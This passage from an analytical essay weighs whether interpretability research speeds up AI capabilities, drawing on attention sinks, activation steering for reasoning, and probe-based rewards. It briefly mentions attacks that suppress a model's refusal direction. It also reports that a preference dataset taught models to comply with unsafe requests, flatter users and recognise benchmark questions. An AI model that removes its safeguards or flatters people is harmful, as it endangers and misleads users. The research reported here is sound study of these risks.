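Qiu and colleagues analysed the best gate after the sweep had found it and gave two reasons why it worked. The first is that it adds a non-linearity between two matrices in each attention head, one that produces the value vectors and one that produces the layer's output. With nothing non-linear between them, the two are equivalent to a single matrix of limited rank, so the gate lets the layer compute more. This explains why a gate after the second matrix hardly helped. The second reason is that the gate is sparse, with an average value of only 0.116. It blocked most of each head's output, and what it blocked depended on the current token, so the head no longer needed a sink.

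Removing the sink accounts for less of the gain than the paper's title might suggest. The gate on the value vectors achieved 78% of the best gate's improvement in perplexity while the first token still received 29.7% of attention. The limited gate achieved almost half of that improvement with the sink nearly intact, and simple rescaling achieved two thirds without a gate. Before the context was extended for the last time, the gated model was only slightly better than the ordinary one on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that sinks may be harmless within a model's training length.

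Bondarenko and colleagues' analysis therefore led them to the right component but gave only part of the reason it helps. Their gate used one number per head and sat in the position that later performed best in the sweep. The most similar variant in the sweep achieved 88% of the best gate's improvement, so a developer who had trusted the 2023 analysis could have skipped most of the 30 variants.

Skipping the 30 runs would have saved a moderate amount of compute. By the usual rule, training takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token. A 400-billion-token run with 2.54 billion active parameters therefore takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations, and 30 of them take about 1.8 × 10²³. That is about 8% of the 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations the same rule gives for training MiMo-V2-Flash, an open model from Xiaomi with 15 billion active parameters and 27 trillion training tokens. Large developers have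 enough compute to search this way without an explanation to guide them, but a university group usually doesn't.

### Which released models use a gate or a learned sink

Both kinds of fix are now in widely used models. The NeurIPS version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* adds that the best gate was used in Qwen3-Next. The researcher Sebastian Raschka's explainer, *Gated attention*, also lists Qwen3.5 and Trinity Large as models with gates. By November 2026, his *LLM Architecture Gallery* recorded gates in Kimi K3's 24 full-attention layers and in large models from Tencent, Meta and StepFun. It mentions no gate for several other large models, including Mistral's trillion-parameter model.

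The other fix is a learned sink, an extra term in the softmax denominator:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

Each head learns its own b. In the earlier example, a b of 10 would have the same effect as the first token. 1,000 irrelevant tokens with scores of 0 would share about 4% of the attention, and the rest would go to no token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes this term in the company's open models and compares it to attention sinks and to "off-by-one" attention. Evan Miller proposed the latter in 2023. It adds 1 to the denominator, which is the same formula with b fixed at 0. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also uses a learned sink and credits both OpenAI and Xiao and colleagues.

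Xiaomi took the idea from gpt-oss and measured its effect. In MiMo-V2-Flash, five of every six layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens, which cuts the memory and computation that attention needs on long texts almost sixfold. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares three layouts in a test model with 32 billion parameters:

| Attention layout | MMLU (exam questions) | BBH (reasoning) | MATH (competition problems) |
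|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 57.3 | 54.7 | 9.5 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, no learned sink | 54.9 | 52.4 | 8.9 |
| Mostly 128-token windows, learned sink | 58.3 | 56.1 | 10.3 |

The learned sink made no difference on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Based on Xiao and colleagues' account, the other gains probably arose because a head with a short window cannot see the start of the text once it is past the first 128 tokens, so it has no natural sink. Xiaomi calls the theory an open research question and relies on the measurements.

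The learned sink does not help in every architecture. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested it in one that selects which parts of a text to attend to. Perplexity did not improve consistently, and the first token remained the main sink in some heads, so the final design omits the learned sink.

Developers adopted these fixes before anyone had a full account of the mechanism. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to a learned constant in the queries, the first MLP's treatment of the position signal, and the structure of the key weights. Disrupting any of the three weakened, removed or moved the sink. The designers of gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next needed to know far less than this, at most that heads sometimes have nothing to contribute. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that giving each head its own learned key and value removes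 the sink, which directly supports that simpler idea.

It is also unclear what the fixes achieve in the largest models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a plan to measure the sinks that remain in Kimi K3. The plan allows for the possibility that large sinks are still there but do no harm.

Potts credits the study of outliers and attention sinks with "numerous fundamental improvements". The learned sink is good evidence for this claim, because published credits trace it from Xiao and colleagues to OpenAI and DeepSeek. The gate is weaker evidence, unless analysis includes taking a design apart to see which piece matters, as Qiu and colleagues did with Switch Heads. Potts counts such informal work as analysis. But tuning nearly always involves some of it, so his definition makes it hard to ask what tuning would have achieved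 without interpretability.

### Improvements within a paradigm and new paradigms

The gate fits well with Hobbhahn and Chan's view that most advances come from trial and error and high-level insight. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”*, a forum post, gives a reason to expect this. It distinguishes improvements within a paradigm, such as better settings or slight changes to an existing architecture, from the discovery of a new paradigm, such as a new architecture or a general result like scaling laws. The author thinks interpretability adds little within a paradigm, because researchers can try a change and measure the result faster than current tools can explain anything. The author is less certain about new paradigms, and warns that this is not an expert's opinion.

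The post reports one counterexample from a commenter named habryka, who says that tools that display what is happening during training often shorten each round of trial and error. Such tools can do this without supplying an insight, as long as they let an engineer see sooner that a run is going wrong.

The argument weakens as experiments take more time and compute. Trying a new setting on a small model may take an hour, but some of the gate's benefits, such as stability at high learning rates, appeared in runs of a trillion tokens or more. When each trial takes a lot of compute, an analysis that cuts 30 candidates to two or three is much more useful. It is also more useful to developers with little compute, who can't run the sweep at all.

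The learned sink doesn't fit neatly on either side of the post's distinction. It adds only one number per head to the architecture. Yet in Xiaomi's tests it took a layout from worse than full attention to better, which made it practical to build a kind of model that needs much less compute. An area that mostly produces small adjustments could therefore still remove an obstacle to a larger change.

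In the post's hypothetical example of a new paradigm, an interpretability team publishes a result that could improve models. Capabilities researchers who had ignored the field rush into it and find it far more productive than their previous methods. The author points out that the gain would still be hard to measure and might be smaller than it seems, because the progress those researchers would otherwise have made elsewhere has to be subtracted.

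### How many others would have found it

Charlie Steiner's *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023) argues that the relevant group of researchers is much smaller than the AI industry, whose size people often cite to dismiss worries about counterfactual gain. Steiner starts with perhaps 300,000 people working on AI and 300 working on alignment. But only about 50 papers at ICML 2022, a leading machine learning conference, dealt with robustness in deep learning, so one good paper would be a fiftieth of that subfield. Many of those papers offered quick fixes for current products, and Steiner guesses that about ten competitors are doing work equally relevant to superintelligent AI.

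Suppose each competing group would solve a problem once in ten years on average, independently of the others. If an eleventh group solves it today, the ten others would have taken about another year. With 1,000 others, the wait would have been about four days. Starting work on the problem speeds things up less than solving it does, because someone else may finish first. With ten competitors, a group that starts today can expect to bring the solution forward by only about a month.

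Steiner cites RLHF as an example of work that stood out from other research. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, developed it for safety before companies pursued it for profit. Steiner accepts that this could have gone differently.

The history of attention sinks fits a crowd of about ten better than one of thousands. In 2023, at least four groups or individuals separately published some version of the finding or a remedy: Bondarenko and colleagues, Miller, Xiao and colleagues, and a group studying image models. Qiu and colleagues write that the last group found redundant tokens acting as "registers" that store attention. Potts counts the registers as an improvement to image models. This timing suggests that if any one of the four had not done the work, the others would have made the same contribution within months.

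The count of four is too low if companies made the same discovery without publishing it. The four were also not fully independent, since Xiao and colleagues cite the other three. Steiner's estimate was for research aimed at future systems, which few companies had reason to fund in 2023. Faster attention on long texts saves money immediately, so interpretability research that bears on it probably has more competition than he assumed, and a lower counterfactual gain.

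### Evidence that would separate "found anyway" from "found sooner"

The publication dates suggest that tuning would have found the gate anyway. Bondarenko and colleagues described theirs in June 2023, but the paper that led to its use in Qwen's models appeared in May 2025. If only the idea had been missing, someone would probably have scaled it up sooner. The field seems to have lacked proof that the gate improved large models, which the sweep supplied. Qiu and colleagues also mention the Forgetting Transformer, another 2025 design that gates the output of softmax attention and performs better for it. If its designers did not know the earlier analysis, they rediscovered the idea independently.

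But Qiu and colleagues knew the 2023 paper and call it the closest to their own. The citation doesn't reveal whether they read it before choosing which positions to test or found it while writing up. Dated experiment logs would show this, along with when a developer first tried a gate, the engineers' stated reason, and how many other ideas were due to be tried before it. Large developers presumably keep such logs but rarely publish them.

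It is more plausible that the earlier work led developers to find the learned sink sooner, because OpenAI and DeepSeek name that work and the formula follows closely from its diagnosis. The time saved could still be short, since adding a constant to a denominator is easy to try and a developer who wanted short attention windows would have had a strong reason to look for what was going wrong.

A controlled trial would give the most direct answer. Researchers could give several teams the same model and compute budget, show half of them the analysis of heads that do nothing, and count the training runs each team needs to reach a target perplexity, such as 5.8. The difference between the two groups' average counts, multiplied by the usual time per run, would estimate how much sooner the analysis leads to the fix. Engineers who have never heard of attention sinks are now hard to find, and AI agents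 running an automated search would be a fair substitute only if their training data left out everything written about sinks. Because the trial would give every team the problem to solve, it could not measure the time an analysis saves by showing engineers that the problem exists.

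## Activation steering, which changes a model only while it runs

Activation steering is a good test of the claim that findings used only at inference carry less risk. StreamingLLM, which also left the weights unchanged, let models handle longer texts but did not improve their answers. Since 2025, however, researchers have used steering to raise models' scores in mathematics and science.

### Computing and adding a steering vector

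A steering vector is usually the difference between a model's average activations, at one layer, on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as ones that bring out step-by-step answers and ones that bring out direct answers:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

While the model runs, the researcher adds α times this vector to the activations at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

An invented example with two dimensions shows the arithmetic.

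| Prompts | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step answers | (3, 1) and (5, 3) | (4, 2) |
| Direct answers | (1, 2) and (1, 4) | (1, 3) |

The steering vector is (3, −1). If a new question produces the activations (2, 2) and α is 0.5, steering changes them to (3.5, 1.5). Suppose this is the last layer and the model can begin its answer only with "First" or "17". The first number is the score for "First", and the second is the score for "17". Steering then raises the probability of "First" from 50% to 88%.

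The researcher can also take the vector from a sparse autoencoder and add the direction of one feature. Both versions assume that the behaviour corresponds to a direction in the activations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of practical uses of mechanistic interpretability, that adding a direction entangled with other concepts can have side effects.

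### Reasons for a low rank

A steering vector fits one layer of one model, because activations are arranged differently in other models. It leaves the weights unchanged, so its effect ends when the user stops adding it. Zhang and colleagues rate steering as moderate in strength and targeted weight updates as high. They also say that steering is usually more sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

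Steering may also be unable to teach a model anything. It uses the same few thousand numbers for every question, which leaves little room for new facts or methods. This fits a study that Zhang and colleagues describe, in which steering worked well on a model's personality but struggled to make it imitate particular public figures, which takes knowledge. The text also often became less coherent.

Kross prefers steering because it adds control, and Barez and colleagues list it among the safety applications of interpretability. But control also includes using a vector to make a model reason better. It can even include removing a safeguard, since some attacks suppress the direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

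### Amplifying features in a reasoning model

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) steered DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on the activations of layer 19. They chose ten words that suggest doubt, reflection or a search for alternatives, and looked for the features most active around them. They inspected the top 200 by hand and kept 46.

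To amplify a feature, they used

h′ = h + γ · f_max · w

where w is the feature's direction, f_max is its highest activation in a sample of text, and γ is the strength, which they set to 2. They tested ten features on AIME 2024 (a difficult mathematics competition for school students), MATH-500 (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Each score below counts the most common of four answers. The feature numbers are only labels.

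| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average tokens on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12,400 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12,000 |
| 16441 | 60.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% | 14,000 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14,100 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11,100 |

The largest gain was only four more correct answers on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, and it came from the best of ten features. Galichin and colleagues had picked nine of the ten features for raising accuracy on MATH-500, so the gains on that test are probably too high. The improvement on GPQA Diamond is better evidence, but it was at most four points. Longer answers don't fully explain the gains, because the feature that helped most on AIME shortened the answers slightly.

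These features fit only one model, but repeating the procedure on another would take little compute. Galichin and colleagues trained their autoencoder on a billion tokens. By the usual rules of thumb, running the model on that text and training the autoencoder takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Meta needed about 7 × 10²³ to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, over 30,000 times as many. A low grade for generality is therefore little evidence of low risk, because a developer can make a new vector for every new model with so little compute.

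Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) took similar features from ordinary step-by-step answers, hoping to improve reasoning without fine-tuning on expensive examples of long worked solutions. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such features to control which strategies, such as backtracking, a reasoning model uses.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) doubt that the "reasoning features" found with sparse autoencoders represent reasoning (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*). They inserted a few words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the features. For each remaining feature, they had a language model write unrelated text that activated it and paraphrases of real reasoning that did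 not, and no feature passed all the tests.

They trace the problem to the autoencoder's penalty on active features. Suppose reasoning text always produces a signal of 1 in the direction for the word "wait", and the rest of the reasoning adds 0.1 in each of 100 other directions. The two parts have equal total strength, because 1² = 100 × 0.1². If the penalty subtracts 0.2 from every value and sets any value below 0.2 to zero, the signal for "wait" shrinks to 0.8 and the other 100 values become zero.

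This criticism matters less for ranking risk than for understanding models, because steering a feature that tracks only a word could still raise a model's scores. A model that writes "wait" more often might check its work more often. But Ma and colleagues also ran a small steering experiment and found minimal changes on their benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt that Galichin and colleagues' gains would recur in other models.

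### Steering base models towards reasoning

Steering has produced larger gains in base models, which have had no post-training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared nine reasoning models with the base models they were built from. Four had learned to reason through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for correct answers. Four had learned through distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's worked solutions. The ninth had gone through both.

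For each pair, Venhoff and colleagues used a very small sparse autoencoder to sort the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step. They then trained one steering vector per kind for the base model. In the combined system, the base model writes the text. Whenever the two models would choose different next tokens, the system uses the reasoning model's activations to identify which kind of step is due and adds the matching vector to the base model's activations.

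The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four pairs. ORZ models learned through RL and R1-Distill models through distillation.

| Base model and reasoning model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, steered | GSM8K, reasoning model | MATH-500, base | MATH-500, steered | MATH-500, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B and ORZ-1.5B | 51.9 | 68.1 | 74.7 | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and ORZ-32B | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
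| Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-8B | 45.6 | 44.0 | 94.3 | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-32B | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |

On average over three mathematics tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model in the RL pairs, and about 11% in the other five pairs. The system steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens in the RL pairs. When Venhoff and colleagues replaced the learned vectors with random ones of the same length in two of the RL pairs, the base models did worse than with no steering.

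The combined system is no use as a product because it has to run the finished reasoning model to decide when to steer, and that model alone nearly always scores higher. The system is useful as evidence about training. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, whereas distillation teaches it new ones. They hope this will help researchers develop reasoning models more efficiently. They accept that the low figure for distillation might instead reflect weaknesses in their vectors.

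### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

A prompt also changes a model only while it runs, and writing one doesn't require interpretability. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) tests steering on Google's small models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A steering vector made by subtracting average activations brought the larger model to 58.68% on GSM8K by consistently making it write the word "First". Adding that word to the prompt worked about as well.

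Single sparse-autoencoder features usually did better than averaged vectors in that comparison, and *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same for every model it covers. But on the Gemma models, a prompt with eight worked examples clearly beat the best steering method on every task, so for models like these, steering adds almost no capability beyond what prompting already provides.

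Steering does much better when researchers train the vectors. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) added a vector to each layer's output, used RL to train only those vectors, and compared the results with ordinary RL, which adjusts every weight. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the paper's four models, trained and tested on the same dataset.

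| Model | Dataset | Before training | Steering vectors only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 |

The Llama models have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so this means training 131,072 numbers instead of 8 billion. The vectors scored within about six points of full training in every row, and higher than it in one.

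The scores near zero make the gain look larger than it was. Sinii and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model put it inside a command for boxed text. A base model can fail to do that even when its arithmetic is right. With different prompts and a more flexible grader, Venhoff and colleagues measured 51.9% on GSM8K for the same Qwen model and 45.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. From those starting points, steering would have added about 22 and 25 points, not 73 and 69. The instruction-tuned Llama, which already scored 66%, gained 21 points.

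### Whether the ability was already there

Sinii and colleagues take their results as evidence that RL strengthens reasoning skills already present in the base model. This interpretation depends on their assumption that a fixed vector can amplify existing features but not create new ones.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider dispute over whether RL gives models new abilities. Some studies found that base models catch up with RL-trained ones when both get many attempts at each problem. For example, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. Other studies found that RL-trained models produce solutions that the base model does not. Recent work reconciles these findings by suggesting that RL can extend a model's abilities only after supervised training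 has supplied the basic skills.

Galichin and colleagues' features seem to be new to the reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. The researchers found none of the 46 features in the base model, and only 4% when they gave the base model reasoning text to read. With both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51% to 60% appeared. The model learned by distillation, and steering its base model recovered almost nothing in Venhoff and colleagues' tests, so it seems to be an exception to the claim in their title. Both results suggest that distillation taught the model something new.

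Whether an ability is new makes little difference to capability-enhancement risk, because a model that goes from solving a problem occasionally to solving it nearly every time is more useful to anyone who runs it. Novelty matters more for counterfactual gain. Developers already use RL to bring out what their base models can do, so steering a base model towards reasoning mostly duplicates a gain they would get anyway.

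### The line between inference and training

Sinii and colleagues' vectors are hard to place on the second criterion. They change activations during inference, but they come from RL, which is a form of training. Once trained, they are also indistinguishable from weights. Adding the same vector b after every token's MLP step is the same as giving the MLP a constant term:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h) + b

Here W₁ and W₂ are the layer's weight matrices and σ is its non-linear function. A developer could save b with the other weights and release the result as an ordinary model. *Label-free steering* (2026) describes a way to train such vectors without the correct answers, using rewards that come entirely from the model's own outputs. Venhoff and colleagues' steering cannot become a constant term, because the system selects a different vector, or none, at each token.

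Weights can also change without training. Zhang and colleagues use a single formula for adding a vector to activations and for adding one to weights. The weight vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base model, and adding it to another version of that base model can transfer a skill without further training. Sorting methods by how easily their gains become permanent would therefore be more informative than sorting them by whether they act during training or inference.

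A developer can make almost any steered behaviour permanent by generating answers with steering, keeping the correct ones, and fine-tuning the unsteered model on them. In a study that Hu and colleagues describe, reflection during inference rarely changed a model's final answer, but including reflective reasoning in the training data made its first attempts more accurate. This gives some reason to fine-tune on steered answers. Researchers can also apply steering during training.

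Steering may not add much to such a dataset. If it raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 54%, as the best features did on GPQA Diamond, a developer without steering needs only 8% more attempts to collect the same number of correct answers. Steering would save more attempts on problems that the unsteered model almost never solves.

Reducing the compute needed for inference also reduces the compute needed for RL training, because the model has to generate several answers to each question before the algorithm updates it. If generation took 70% of the compute in a training run, a method that made generation use 20% less would cut the run's total by 14%. After training, the same method would let the model write 12,500 tokens with the compute previously needed for 10,000. Longer reasoning often improves answers, but only up to a point. Hu and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy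 rose with length, peaked and then fell.

### What two surveys put in each group

Two surveys from January 2026, by Hu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, distinguish using interpretability during training from using it at inference. Zhang and colleagues make this distinction only for efficiency, and put steering for better reasoning under a separate heading for capability.

| Survey | Training | Inference |
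|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Using attention patterns to set rewards or choose which answers to sample; optimising predictions read from middle layers | Steering a model with findings about how its reasoning is structured or represented |
| Zhang and colleagues, on efficiency | Fine-tuning only selected neurons or attention heads; tracking internal measures to decide when to stop | Skipping tokens, layers or experts that contribute little; storing less sensitive layers with fewer bits |

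In their section on inference, Hu and colleagues soon return to training. Their only detailed example is evidence that RL may not use all of a model's layers effectively, and they recommend using this evidence to design new training algorithms and architectures. Zhang and colleagues include Sinii and colleagues' vectors among methods for steering a model's reasoning as it runs, although the vectors come from RL training.

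Efficient inference methods also vary in how much they depend on interpretability. One method identifies the attention heads that retrieve information from long texts, keeps the full memory for those heads, and gives the others a small fixed memory. This requires knowing what particular heads do. Another compares each layer's input with its output and removes the layers that change it least. An engineer could do this without a theory of what any layer computes, and could find the same layers by removing them one at a time and measuring the loss in accuracy.

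## Using interpretability signals in training

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by Thomas McGrath, chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes using interpretability to decide what a model learns from each piece of training data. McGrath calls this intentional design. Unlike most steering, it shapes the model's weights. If work that changes training carries the most risk of making AI more capable, intentional design should rank near the top.

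Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data or rewards, and train again. McGrath wants them to see what a model is about to learn during training and directly change what it learns. He compares this to moving from selective breeding to genetic engineering. He expects most of the early benefit to come in post-training, because a model has formed most of its internal structure by then.

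### Splitting an update into features

For each batch of text, the training algorithm computes a gradient, taken here as the direction in which to change the model's numbers to reduce its error fastest. It can compute a gradient for activations as well as for weights. Goodfire compares the gradient in the residual stream with the directions of a sparse autoencoder's features, and gives each feature j a score:

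sⱼ = average over tokens t of aⱼₜ (wⱼ · gₜ)

Here aⱼₜ is the feature's activation at token t, wⱼ is its direction, and gₜ is the gradient at that token. A high score suggests that training on the text would strengthen the feature. The invented example below has one token, with a gradient of (2, 1).

| Feature | Direction | Activation | Direction · gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | 6 |
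| Pirate speech | (0, 1) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Encouraging language | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

McGrath gives the example of a text in which a model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts teaches the model to do arithmetic better and to always talk like a pirate. The scores also show smaller things the model learns, such as a habit of starting sentences with "So". Because each feature has an automatically written label, a developer could in principle say "stop talking like a pirate" and have software find the matching part of the update.

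McGrath describes this way of reading gradients as "somewhat hacky". One weakness is that the formula gives a score of zero to any feature that is inactive throughout the text, even if training on the text would later activate it.

### Why deleting a direction fails

A developer who wanted a model to learn the arithmetic but not the pirate accent might delete the pirate direction from every update. According to Goodfire, this eventually fails. Predicting the pirate words in the training text still lowers the error, so the model learns another way to represent them.

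Suppose a model's score for a pirate word is x + 0.3y, where x is the strength of the pirate feature and y is the strength of another feature that helps a little. One ordinary update raises x by 0.1 and y by 0.03, so the score rises by 0.109. If the developer blocks x, the same update raises the score by only 0.009. Training then needs about 12 times as many steps but still reaches the same score.

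McGrath concludes that a method should not work against gradient descent, the algorithm that makes these updates. Steering during training follows this rule. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), a later Goodfire study, explains the method in general terms. While the model trains on the pirate text, the developer adds the pirate vector to its activations. The model then already gives pirate words a high probability, so training on the text does little to build the habit into the weights. The developer stops adding the vector when training ends.

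McGrath admits that simpler methods, such as writing arithmetic examples without the accent, could also remove it. He claims that his approach has the advantage of needing no extra data and working on each example as the model trains.

### Rewards from a probe

RL needs a reward for every answer. In mathematics, a program can compare the answer with a known one, but checking the facts in a long essay takes a person or a language model that can search the web. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026), Goodfire's first demonstration of intentional design, replaced most of this checking with probes.

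They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. Their data came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers in fields such as law, biology and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model with web search, labelled a collection of Gemma's answers, and four probes learned to predict the labels from Gemma's activations. The system works as follows:

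1. A probe locates each factual claim in an answer.
2. Another probe estimates whether the claim is false.
3. If it probably is, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct the claim.
4. One of two further probes scores the result, depending on whether Gemma retracted or corrected.

This last score, multiplied by Gemma's ratings of whether the text is legible and on topic, is the reward.

During training, a frozen copy of Gemma processes the text written by the model being trained, and the scoring probes evaluate the copy's activations. The reward therefore depends only on the text, and RL makes high-scoring corrections more likely. Prasad and colleagues found that after training, the scoring probes worked about as well on the trained model's own activations, so a developer who uses the system needs to run only one model.

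Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's shorter account of the same work, reports a test on 999 questions that it had kept out of training. Hallucinations, meaning false claims, fell by 58%:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text make later claims more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve individual false claims | 13 |

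Only the first row describes a change that remains when the model runs without the probes. The rest depends on the probes at inference, and for the best result the model also wrote 32 candidate corrections for each suspect claim. When Prasad and colleagues kept the corrections out of the text, the total reduction was 31%. The original Gemma achieved about the same reduction without RL, using the same detection probes and placing its own corrections in the text. Like the steering vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained with RL, this method belongs on both sides of the second criterion.

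Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps with Gemini and web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times the $3,818 cost of the probes. Elsewhere, Goodfire puts the cost of the probes at about $2,500 for all 360 steps. The 90-fold difference overstates the saving over ordinary practice, because Gemini with web search is an unusually expensive judge and many developers already use reward models, which are networks trained to predict a judge's verdicts.

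Another comparison is better evidence that Gemma's internals were useful. Prasad and colleagues had the original model write 256 corrections for each false claim. They then selected the best one using either the probes or Gemma's own ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. Corrections selected with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations contained information about the quality of its corrections that its ratings did not reflect.

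General performance did not improve:

| Test | Original Gemma | Trained Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 55.4 | 55.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| Average of all ten tests | 63.4 | 63.4 |

The test set-up may have hidden some changes. Google reports 83.8 on MATH and 94.4 on GSM8K for the same model, far above what Prasad and colleagues measured before training. Their hallucination measure could also share errors with the labels used to train the probes, because both relied on much the same Gemini prompts and tools. They checked samples by hand to guard against this.

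### Finding unwanted lessons in training data

Bhalla and colleagues used sparse-autoencoder features to audit Dolci, a widely used open dataset with a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make the preferred answers more likely. The researchers predicted that DPO would strengthen groups of features that were more active in the preferred answers. Across the whole dataset, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed. Predictions about particular types of prompt explained 58%.

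The audit found pairs that encouraged behaviour a developer would not want. Some trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, and tests confirmed that it resisted them less after DPO. Others encouraged it to flatter people who asked about physics, or to recognise questions from well-known benchmarks.

To remove such a lesson, a developer can subtract a feature's score from the reward:

r′ = r − λs

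Here s measures how strongly an answer expresses the unwanted feature, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The effect follows from a standard result for training in which a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point. The ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If β is 1 and bold text adds 0.7 to the reward, training doubles the odds of an answer with bold text. Subtracting 0.7 from the reward for those answers removes the incentive to use bold text.

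Bhalla and colleagues tried this and several alternatives on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Changing the reward was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse harmful requests more often without also refusing harmless ones more often. It also kept much of the general accuracy that DPO adds.

Results were weaker for four narrower faults, including the flattery about physics. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented web links was statistically reliable. The method can also strengthen a trait, but when Bhalla and colleagues used it to make a model more playful, general accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the correction. These experiments permanently changed the weights to remove faults or alter the model's manner, but general accuracy at best stayed about the same.

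### Choosing what to train on

The clearest gain in performance comes from *Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Tsinghua University used features to select and order training problems. They started with 103,000 mathematics problems, had a small model attempt each one, and split the resulting gradients into features to see which features each problem would change.

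They kept problems with strong gradients and dropped weaker ones that pointed in nearly the same direction. For example, if three problems have gradients of (3, 0.3), (2, 0.2) and (0.2, 2) over two features, the second can be dropped because it is weaker than the first and points in the same direction, while the third is worth keeping because it points in a different one. They also kept every problem that the small model always failed. This left about 43% of the dataset.

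Next, they sorted the remaining problems into ten clusters by the features each one activated. Within a cluster, training went from easy problems to hard ones. Each batch came mainly from one cluster, with a few problems from another.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests after 900 training steps, and the average number of steps to reach a target score, which for each test is the lowest final score of any method compared. The middle row shows the most accurate rival method. For the smaller model, this was ordering problems by labelled difficulty, and for the larger one it was a method based on raw activations.

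| Training data | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Steps, 1.5B model | Accuracy, 7B model | Steps, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All problems, ordinary RL | 49.5% | 537 | 60.0% | 313 |
| Most accurate rival method | 50.6% | 463 | 61.4% | 250 |
| Selected and ordered by features | 52.6% | 310 | 61.9% | 223 |

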